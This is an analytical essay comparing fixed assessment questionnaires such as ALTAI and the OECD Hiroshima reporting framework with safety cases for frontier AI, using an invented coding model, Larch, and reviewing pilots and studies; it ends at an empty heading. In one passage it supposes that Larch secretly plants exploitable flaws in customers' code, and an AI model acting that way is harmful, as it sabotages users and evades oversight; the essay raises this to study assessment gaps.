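# Fixed question lists versus developer-written safety cases for frontier AI models

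## The two instruments and what it means for one to fail

Fixed question lists and safety cases are two instruments for making AI developers account for the safety of their models. A fixed question list is a standard set of questions, written by someone other than the developer, that every developer answers. One example is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in July 2020. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Both lead to a verdict that a company board, regulator or customer may rely on, and that verdict can be wrong.

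Safety cases came to AI from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of design until the system goes out of service. AI developers have adopted the term faster than the practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some developers publish risk reports, which argue that risk is at a particular level, much as safety cases do but often less formally.

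Both instruments matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A fixed threshold can become outdated as models improve, so SB 53 also requires a state department to advise every year on whether to update the definition. The capability definition is better for comparing safety assessments because, as Brundage and colleagues note, capabilities bear more directly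 on risk than computing power does.

### One model, two assessments

Suppose a developer plans to offer an invented frontier model, Larch, as a coding assistant to anyone with an online account. One hazard is that Larch could help a person with no security training break into a company's network. A fixed list might include the question "Have you tested whether the model can help an unskilled user carry out a cyberattack?" The developer has run such a test, so it answers yes and attaches a description. That answer would be true even if the test had been a poor one, or if Larch had broken into every practice network the testers gave it. A better list would also require the method and the result, but its drafters would have to anticipate each follow-up question for every developer.

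In a safety case, the developer begins with a claim about the outcome, namely that Larch, offered through this channel and with these safeguards, is acceptably unlikely to enable a serious cyberattack. The developer needs a standard for "acceptably". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for a comparable model and treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. The developer then has to argue that Larch failed the attack tasks in testing, that the testers tried hard enough that a capable model would have succeeded, that real intrusions are no easier than the tasks, and that staff monitoring would catch most of what the tests missed. Any of these steps may be mistaken, and a critic can point to the one that is. The test that settled the question on the list is now one piece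 of evidence, and the developer has to explain why it is enough.

Buhl and colleagues draw the same distinction. They describe a safety case as more than a checklist of good practices the developer has followed, because it must explain why the information provides sufficient assurance, and it starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

Neither instrument reveals a hazard that nobody has thought of. Suppose Larch also plants exploitable flaws in the code it writes for customers. If no question on the list covers this, a complete and honest set of answers will leave it out. So will a safety case whose claim covers only attacks by users. A broader claim, that Larch poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, would require the developer to argue that its search for hazards was thorough, and a reviewer could at least challenge that argument.

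### Writing, answering and checking

Arguments about the two instruments often conflate three choices: who writes the questions, who answers them, and who checks the answers. Lists and cases differ in the first, since an outside body writes the questions on a list. With a safety case, a regulator may set the overall standard, but the developer decides which claims to defend and therefore which questions the case must answer. The developer supplies the answers under both instruments.

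Both question lists and safety cases can be checked. ALTAI is a self-assessment, but an inspector can verify every answer on a list. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces a safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers act on it. If the reviewer works for the developer, the safety case is a self-assessment too. The complaint that companies mark their own work is therefore about missing checks, and it applies as much to an unreviewed safety case as to an unreviewed list.

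Current European practice shows that these choices can be made separately. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had considerable powers to check providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Yet Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly define what compliance, safety and even "frontier" mean. They also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these are choices. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as two separate gaps, so requiring developers to provide evidence would not ensure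 that anyone independently verified it.

### Negligent and deceptive developers

How much a missing check matters depends on whether the developer is negligent or deceptive. A negligent developer does not look for hazards it ought to find, but does not knowingly mislead anyone. The developer of Larch would be negligent if it ran one quick test with default settings and sincerely wrote "tested". A deceptive developer knows of a hazard and arranges its answers or its argument to hide it. The developer of Larch would be deceptive if an early test showed Larch breaking into networks and the company reported only a later, weaker test.

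The labels describe conduct towards a particular hazard, so a company can be careless about one hazard and dishonest about another. Some cases fall between the two, as when managers would rather not know about a hazard. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. A team that gives in may miss a hazard it would otherwise have found. Nobody has lied at that point, so this counts as negligence, even though not knowing is convenient.

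Legislators already recognise both types. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless developer can therefore still be in breach. The EU's AI Act treats the two types alike. Under its *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for "intentionally or negligently" supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

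Negligence and deception, however, are very different to detect. Brundage and colleagues separate error from fraud, as financial auditors do, and propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can spot glaring gaps but not intentional concealment. At the second level, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and interview staff across several departments. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, provided the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels address deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was yet feasible. Whichever instrument auditors are checking, a method that catches negligence may therefore do little to catch deception.

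### What a pass is worth

Three properties determine how much trust a verdict deserves. Detection power is how much less often an unsafe system passes than a safe one. Gaming resistance is how much of that power remains when the developer tries to get an unsafe system to pass. Auditability is how easily an outsider can check whether the answers or claims are true and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check than truth, because an outsider can test a statement directly but has to search for what the developer left out.

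Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts detection power into numbers:

odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe)

The fraction on the right is the multiplier for a pass. If safe and unsafe systems pass an instrument equally often, its multiplier is 1, and a pass gives no information about whether a system is safe.

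Suppose that 80% of models like Larch are safe before any assessment, or odds of 4 to 1, and that 95% of safe models pass. If 30% of unsafe models also pass, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The odds rise to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. Now suppose that deceptive developers know how to present unsafe models and get 90% of them through. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and raises the probability of safety from 80% to only 81%. For 1,000 models, 800 of them safe, the results are as follows.

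| | 30% of unsafe models pass | 90% of unsafe models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 60 | 180 |
| Multiplier from a pass | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| Chance that a model is safe after a pass | 93% | 81% |
| Chance that a model is safe after a fail | 22% | 67% |

The difference between the two columns reflects gaming resistance. Auditability is not in the formula, but it affects whether an outsider can tell which column applies. In practice, the outsider faces a mix of honest and deceptive developers. If one in five unsafe models comes from a deceptive developer, 42% of unsafe models pass overall, and a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 99% from the same starting point would take a multiplier of about 25, so fewer than 4% of unsafe models could pass.

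The approach has a precedent in safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by the safety-case specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes a method of weighing evidence by comparing how likely it would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied related measures to part of a case about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting figures on these quantities and prefer grades such as low, medium and high. That caution is sound here because the pass rates above are invented, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in any industry. The formula is still useful because it directs attention to how often unsafe systems pass, which can't be inferred from a high pass rate among reputable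 developers.

### Missing the hazard and false assurance

An instrument can fail by missing the hazard, so that an unsafe model passes. It can also fail by giving false assurance, so that people stop looking when they would otherwise have continued. If everyone knows that an assessment is weak, a missed hazard does limited further damage, because regulators and outside testers carry on as before. The damage grows when they trust the pass more than they should. If someone believes the left-hand column of the table when the right-hand column is true, they will put the chance that a passed model is unsafe at 7%, when it is actually 19%.

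Safety engineers have long worried about this. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that become a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamp a decision. The risk may be growing. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but time pressure has reduced scrutiny, and AI tools can now generate documents that appear coherent without any human understanding behind them. Question lists have the same problem, since a language model can fill in a form at least as easily as it can write an argument. Independent checking does not remove this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower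 task that auditors perform.

False assurance can make an instrument worse than none at all. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 models are unsafe. Suppose that without an instrument, outside testers would examine every model and keep half of the unsafe ones off the market, leaving 100 in use. Now suppose that models must pass an assessment to reach the market, and the testers no longer examine those that pass. If 30% of the unsafe models pass, 60 reach the market, which is an improvement. If 90% pass, 180 do. If the testers had still examined the models that passed and caught half of the unsafe ones, 90 would have reached the market in the second case, slightly fewer than with no instrument.

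## How the European assessment list works and what its pilots tested

The pass rates in the Larch example were invented. ALTAI is an obvious place to look for real ones, because it is among the best-known question lists for AI and several hundred people and organisations took part in a trial of an early version. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the European Commission convened in June 2018, wrote the list. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. The group presented a pilot version with its ethics guidelines in April 2019 and the final list on 17 July 2020, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

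### From seven requirements to a diagram

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) has seven sections, one for each requirement that the High-Level Expert Group on AI set for trustworthy AI: human control over the system, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Organisations may pick the questions that suit their system and add others, so ALTAI is less fixed in use than it looks. A developer can leave out an awkward question without breaking any rule.

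Before using the list, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a review of whether the system could infringe rights such as privacy or freedom of expression. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* contains sample questions for this review, including whether the system might discriminate against people because of their sex, ethnic origin or disability. The review takes place outside the web tool, and *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) points out that an organisation could skip it, or do badly on it, with no significant effect on its ALTAI result.

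A team then answers the questions. *How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends a mix of designers, data scientists, lawyers, procurement staff, managers and the front-end staff who will work with the system. In the web tool, white questions collect a description of the system, and the answers to blue ones contribute to recommendations. Red text marks where the organisation can rate its own compliance with the requirement. The tool skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant. At the end, it draws a radar diagram with a score for each requirement and lists its recommendations. Only the organisation receives these results.

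Radclyffe and colleagues note that users cannot see how much each question contributes to an ALTAI score, or what the tool does with written answers. The tool also has no pass mark, so anyone who wants a verdict from it has to choose a threshold. The developer chooses both the answers and, in the red text, the grade.

If the developer of Larch found in testing that the model could break into company networks, the developer could still answer the following questions truthfully. Radclyffe and colleagues reproduce three of them, and the one about misuse appears in *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online extract from the list.

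| Question in ALTAI | Truthful answer | What the developer need not mention |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you red-team and/or pen-test the system?" | Yes | The testers got Larch to carry out an attack every time they tried |
| Did you assess the risk of "possible malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use"? | Yes | The assessment put the risk high, and the company went ahead |
| "Did you define risks, risk metrics, and risk levels of the AI system" for each use? | Yes | The company set the acceptable level after seeing the results |
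| "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" | Yes | No third party has audited it |

A developer with a safe model would give the same four answers, so the answers don't help tell a safe model from an unsafe one (a multiplier of 1). The questions are some help in identifying developers who have done nothing, because a company that has never tried to make its system fail must either answer no or lie.

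Other questions concern the system itself, such as whether it could "have a negative impact on society at large or democracy". The answer is yes for any widely used general-purpose model, even an acceptably safe one, because the question is about whether such an impact is possible, not how likely it is.

### What the 2019 pilot measured

The pilot version had 131 items. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and drew more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They could give feedback through an online survey or in-depth interviews with selected organisations, or by sharing good practice on the European AI Alliance, a public forum. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* adds that there were fifty interviews and that the survey had two questionnaires, one for technical and one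 for non-technical respondents.

All three channels collected opinions about the list. When the pilot began, the news site AIhub reported that the interviews were meant to show what implementing the list would involve in different sectors. The European Commission later said the feedback helped it understand how an organisation could implement the list and where the questions still needed tailoring.

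The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) found room for improvement in the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. It reports that, in response, it shortened the list, made the wording plainer and more consistent, removed overlaps, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also introduced the jumps between questions and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in the final list, though many have sub-questions and the figure is not directly comparable with the pilot's 131 items.

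None of these accounts mentions comparing the answers with a system's known condition. The pilot tested usability and did not estimate how often an unsafe system would appear safe.

Such a test would have required systems with known faults, perhaps because they had already caused an incident, and comparable systems believed to be sound. The teams responsible for them would have completed the list, and the HLEG would have compared the two sets of answers against a pass mark fixed in advance. Fifty interviews could have been enough. With 20 unsafe systems, about six would pass if the true pass rate were 30% and about 18 if it were 90%, and chance would rarely make one rate look like the other.

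However, few companies would volunteer a system they knew to be faulty, and several of the seven requirements have no agreed standard for checking an answer. Experts disagree, for example, about what makes a system fair. Technical robustness and safety would have been the easiest requirement to start with, because testers can plant a security flaw and see whether the answers reveal it.

The pilot was an even weaker test of whether companies can game the list. Participants had volunteered, and no licence or contract depended on their answers, so they had little reason to disguise a bad system. Even if the list had worked perfectly for them, that would not show how well it works when a company needs a good result.

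### What critics raised during the pilot

Kleczewski and Strowel, of the Belgian legal research centre CRIDES, did see the weakness in *General Remarks Concerning the Assessment List*, though they did not describe it in terms of detection. They objected that too many questions called for a yes or no while relying on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", or asked only whether a procedure existed. If a company has set up a procedure, somebody there presumably thought it suitable. That person will probably also answer the question, and people seldom criticise their own work.

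This argument holds even if everyone is honest. The engineer who chose a weak test for Larch, and believes in it, will report that the testing was appropriate. That answer repeats the engineer's original judgement, but a reader of the list may mistake it for a check.

The HLEG's decision to use fewer such adjectives dealt with only part of the objection. Deleting "appropriate" from a question about whether a company has an appropriate process makes the question less subjective but easier to answer with a yes. Some of the adjectives also remain in the final list, which includes a question about whether the developer has matched its testing requirements to the "appropriate levels of stability and reliability", in the wording of *Human Agency and Oversight*.

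Kleczewski and Strowel proposed a more promising remedy, in which companies track how their procedures are used and report when those procedures fail. An outsider could compare such a record with incident logs or customer complaints. A careless developer would have trouble producing the record, and a deceptive one would have to falsify it, which is riskier than ticking a box dishonestly.

Kleczewski and Strowel also doubted that companies would publish candid answers. The HLEG's guidelines encouraged organisations to share their results and open questions with the public. They replied that trade secrets would prevent full disclosure, and that a company which published its doubts would be admitting that it had created a potential risk and accepted it on a "wait and see" basis. If they are right, the public will see mostly reassuring answers. The web tool's confidentiality makes it easier for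 a team to be frank with itself. That may be sensible for an internal exercise, but it gives ALTAI almost no auditability unless a company chooses to release its answers and the documents behind them.

They also wanted the list to make clear that the best outcome may be not to deploy an AI system, and to indicate when an organisation should consider that option. A diagram and a set of recommendations steer a team towards improving a system, and the team can work through both without discussing whether to abandon it.

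Industry wanted a less demanding list. In *Initial Lessons Learned From Piloting the EU's AI Ethics Assessment List*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Chivot called for removing every question about explainability, arguing that developers cannot fully explain all AI systems. Chivot also objected to making transparency a requirement and to questions that duplicated one another or existing EU law. The HLEG kept both explainability and transparency but tried to remove the duplication.

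A task force on AI and cybersecurity at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, reviewed the pilot list item by item. Its members included academics, companies, policymakers and civil society. According to *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin, 2020), the task force considered whether each item referred to existing legislation or to moral principles, whether it treated attacks on AI as fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks, and whether it suited different levels of risk. It also considered whether developers and small companies could easily measure and implement what the item required, and whether the list would create obstacles for industry.

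These criteria are reasonable for a voluntary tool, but none of them concerns whether an item would expose a faulty system. The measurement criterion comes closest, but developers can easily measure many things that have little to do with safety. Pupillo and colleagues judged the public engagement a success because more than 450 stakeholders had signed in. The Commission's lower figure of more than 350 may count only those who went on to take part.

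### Four assessments of one system

Researchers have since applied ALTAI to a range of real systems and prototypes. One of these studies shows how much a score can depend on who fills in the list, although none of them set out to measure detection power either. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) examined a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. The three researchers had backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They practised on one section and discussed how to interpret its questions, then each completed the list independently. Two senior employees of the company completed it together.

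The results still differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's assessment produced a score of zero, the other two researchers' assessments produced scores of around 3, and the company's produced a score of around 4. With a pass mark of 2.5, the same system would have failed once and passed three times. The scores were closer on technical robustness and safety, where all of them were low.

The company's high score for transparency is striking because it had bought the recommender ready-made, and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked internally. But the company was not simply flattering itself, since its answers produced scores of only about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements. Without an independent examination of the recommender, nobody can say which of the four assessments was most accurate. The transparency scores can't all be right, though,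 and that much noise would make any pass mark less likely to detect inadequate systems.

Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation partly to missing documentation and differences in expertise, and suggest that ALTAI works best for systems an organisation has built itself or knows in detail. A frontier developer would have more information about its own model than this company had about its recommender, so its staff might disagree less. But their agreement would be weak evidence that the answers were right if they all shared the same blind spots. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the diagrams are useful for discussion but should not serve as objective measurements. The company found the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, though it also called the method thorough.

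Tokas and colleagues found the tool's recommendations relevant but generic, and could not trace them back to particular answers. One was to install a "stop button", which suits a robot better than an online shop. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a separate study of an industrial system, in which a mixed team of business and technical staff obtained lower scores on human oversight and on societal well-being. The tool generated no recommendations for either.

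### Who decides that a question applies

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year EU research programme in neuroscience and computing. In late 2021 its ethics team turned ALTAI into an online survey for the project's researchers, and later analysed 115 responses. Of these, 75 came from people who said they did not work with AI. Another 26 said they did, but that their system was not significant, meaning that it was not designed to interact with people in a way that might affect them or society. The survey ended there for both groups, so only 14 people went on to the questions about possible harms.

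Of the 115 respondents, 101 left before any question about hazards because of how they described their own work. They may all have been right, but the ethics team found that researchers were unsure whether the definition of AI covered what they did, and a wrong answer at this stage removes every later question. The jumps that the HLEG added to ALTAI after the pilot create a similar risk. They spare honest users a lot of irrelevant work, but they also let developers skip relevant questions by misclassifying a system, whether through negligence or to deceive.

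Eight of the 14 remaining respondents accepted that faults, attacks or misuse could have damaging effects. When asked for safeguards, several assigned responsibility to the clinicians who would interpret the output or to whoever eventually built an application. One acknowledged geographical bias in the data but denied that it raised any issue of discrimination. Another, whose work had no ethics mechanism, replied that a neural network raised no ethical concerns. The ethics team concluded that the respondents knew the general issues but often had a limited grasp of how these applied to their own research.

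The team could see respondents deflecting questions because the survey required written explanations, which people outside the respondents' research groups read critically. Yes and no answers alone would have hidden most of this. The sample was very small, and the team changed ALTAI's wording and surveyed individuals rather than the multidisciplinary teams the HLEG recommends. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often people deflect such questions, but it shows how they do it.

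### A braking system and a dental tool

A good set of answers does not require a finished product. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They invented a supplier, Company X, and worked out what the company would have to do to comply. Two of them drafted the assessment, two others refined it with a focus on ethics, and four more checked it from an industrial perspective.

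Most of the list was relevant. The exceptions were questions about direct interaction with users, which the carmaker would handle, and the whole section on societal and environmental well-being, which was too broad for a supplier of one component. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could be made compliant and that suitable safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy ALTAI. They used the list as a design guide, which is legitimate, and it led them to plan data controls, logging and bias tests. But many of their answers describe what an imaginary company would do. An outsider who received the same answers from a real company would need other evidence that the controls existed and worked.

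The main danger in SMIRK was that it might brake hard for a pedestrian who was not there and cause a car behind to run into it. Borg and colleagues identified this in a separate hazard analysis workshop. A team could have reached the same finding while answering ALTAI's general questions about design faults and their consequences, but the questions do not provide a method for doing so. Borg and colleagues also observe that in the robustness section, developers must themselves argue that their measures are sufficient, much as they would in a safety case.

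Borg and colleagues also found that the accountability section still overlapped with the sections on safety and transparency, despite the HLEG's efforts to remove duplication. They recommended a clearer structure, separate versions for different stages of development, and adaptations for particular industries. Industry-specific questions could reveal more problems, because a question about false alarms in automatic braking is harder to answer vaguely than one about risk in general. But someone would have to write them and keep them up to date for each industry.

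Vivel-Couso, Vila-Blanco and colleagues built AgeX, a system that explains estimates of a person's age based on dental X-rays (*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images*, 2026). Such estimates can help determine whether someone is legally an adult in criminal or migration proceedings. The developers completed ALTAI themselves, and AgeX scored an average of 4.40 out of 5. Its lowest score was 3.66, for human agency and oversight.

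Vivel-Couso and colleagues noted that AgeX leaves all decisions to dental experts. They responded to the score by adding a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy. Meaningful oversight depends on how often dentists accept a wrong estimate and whether they could recognise one. The disclaimer may remind dentists to think twice, but it does not show either of these things. The developers saw no need for changes under most of the other requirements, because AgeX is a prototype they intend to use only for presenting their research.

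To test the system's written explanations, the developers in the same study asked seven dental experts to rate four case reports in several formats. The experts said the shortest format contained too little information and gave it 2.54 out of 5 on that point. These outside raters could report problems with the explanations, but only the developers had a say in the trustworthiness score.

### The case for ALTAI

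Much of this criticism holds ALTAI to a standard that the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) never claimed for it. The group offered the list for self-evaluation, to help organisations understand what risks a system might create and whether they had suitable processes in place. The instructions include a disclaimer that the group does not guarantee a system's compliance with the seven requirements. The European Commission likewise states that the list creates no legal rights or obligations towards third parties. The HLEG finished the list more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and wrote it for AI systems of all kinds, with no particular attention to frontier models.

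ALTAI has earned some praise as a prompt for reflection. Radclyffe and colleagues credit it with moving the discussion from general principles to procedures and giving organisations a practical place to start. Partners in SHAPES, an EU project on technology for older people, considered it reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. The fourfold assessment in Norway is better evidence on reliability than these users' opinions because it measured agreement directly. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues drew on their work with AI teams and judged the list suitable as the core of an ethics assessment if other tools supplement it.

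These benefits go to developers who want to find their own mistakes. A negligent developer may gain the most, since a question about something it has never considered can prompt a search it would not otherwise have made. Surgical checklists rely on a similar effect. A question helps only if someone takes it seriously, which is why *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* rejects bare yes or no answers and recommends that designers justify choosing one safeguard over another. A developer who did this for every answer would be writing parts of a safety case. A deceptive developer already knows about the hazard, so it learns nothing from the question, and nobody can contradict its answer in a confidential self-assessment.

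False assurance becomes a risk when people outside the team rely on the result. Radclyffe and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a strong ALTAI score could say, after a failure, that it had done everything reasonably expected of it. They consider this an advantage as long as the list is kept up to date, but they acknowledge that independent audits would do more for trust. A company that filled in the list carelessly or dishonestly could say the same, and its score would look no different. Some developers already claim more for the self-assessment than the HLEG did. Vivel-Couso and colleagues write in their discussion of ethics that addressing the issues in their self-assessment allows a comprehensive evaluation of AgeX, "thereby ensuring its trustworthiness for deployment in real-world applications".

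## Standard questions put to frontier developers

An organisation that completes ALTAI can keep its answers private, so outsiders cannot use them to compare developers. Two other fixed question lists have produced public results for frontier developers. One is a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7, which developers fill in themselves. The other is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which outside researchers score. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies appear in both, so comparing the two gives some idea of what an outside scorer adds.

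### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December. The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor how organisations apply the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven sections on risk evaluation, security, public reporting, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and wider social benefits. Most questions in this first version were open-ended, and developers could answer at any length.

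The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (OECD, 2026) on 28 May 2026, with a more structured format and new questions on AI agents. Much of it consists of tick-boxes, with options such as "internal red teaming" and "independent third-party red teaming" (red teaming is testing by people who actively search for failures). A more demanding question covers who decides to deploy a model, what evidence and criteria they require, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. A full answer would resemble the outline of a safety case, but the developer need only describe the process "briefly" and need not report what the evidence showed for any particular model.

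By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Cohere joined in 2026. The framework is open to almost any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI, so a French public transport operator also joined in 2026, and a preparatory school in Korea has reported twice. Amazon and Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use version 2.0, but neither is listed among the 2026 reports.

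The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate "to the best of their knowledge", which a negligent developer can do in good faith. A deceptive developer would break the rule, but the penalty is just removal from the list of participants, which the OECD could impose only after someone else discovered the falsehood.

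The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, mainly describes what companies said they did. Many organisations reported red teaming, for instance, and developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. ALTAI offers much the same benefit.

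Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers remained "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies seldom separated existing practices from planned ones, and they described red teaming without giving error rates or test results. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions' wording, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?"

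They also found that 13 organisations described the company as a whole, 10 mixed company-wide policies with details of specific models, and only one focused on models. The focus on the company may matter more than the lack of detail. If the developer of Larch had released a safe model the year before, a company-wide account of its testing programme could be identical for both models, and readers could not tell from it which one was unsafe.

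### Two answers to one question

The first version of the questionnaire required developers to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. Anthropic and OpenAI published their answers on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the company's website, the Transparency Hub, on internal and external risk assessments.

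OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) devotes several paragraphs to the question. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who had access to successive versions for several months. It also worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with the independent testing organisations METR and Apollo. Where possible, it reported their findings in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

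The longer answer is useful because others can check it. METR could easily contradict a false statement about METR, and anyone can compare the answer with the system cards. But the number of red teamers only measures effort, and OpenAI did not give the share of attacks that succeeded or the result that would have stopped the launch. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI stated a general rule that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, but it did not show how the rule applied to GPT-4o.

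Anthropic's answer only refers readers to another source, but this is not evidence that the company tested less. In reply to another question, Anthropic said that its public documentation included the results of its evaluations and red teaming. However, a company can later change a linked page, and Bogen and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to track the company's practices over time.

Both companies have since filed newer reports, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make answers easier to compare but leave out some detail. For example, a company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it gives 100 outside testers several months or two outside testers an afternoon.

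### How Stanford's researchers score the index

Foundation models, which include frontier models, are general-purpose models on which other products are built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it had disclosed the required information. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it.

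Seven companies wrote reports that addressed every indicator. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers assembled each report from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion.

That figure slightly overstates the scorers' consistency because most indicators earned no point. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, and two people who awarded 31% of the points at random would agree 57% of the time. Even so, the scorers agreed far more closely than the people who applied ALTAI to the Norwegian shopping platform. The scorers also had an easier job, because checking whether a document gives the size of a training dataset is simpler than judging whether a system is transparent.

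Each company then saw its scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. After seeing where they were losing points, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the average final score.

The final average was 40.69. IBM had the highest score, 95, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, 14.

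| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 is not a like-for-like comparison, because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, and several of the others became stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria but still treats Meta's drop from 60 to 31 as a significant decrease in transparency. That reading has some support, since Amazon faced the same new list and lost only two points. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because the company supplied its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The clearest evidence of decline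 is that companies stopped publishing specific facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What an outside scorer adds

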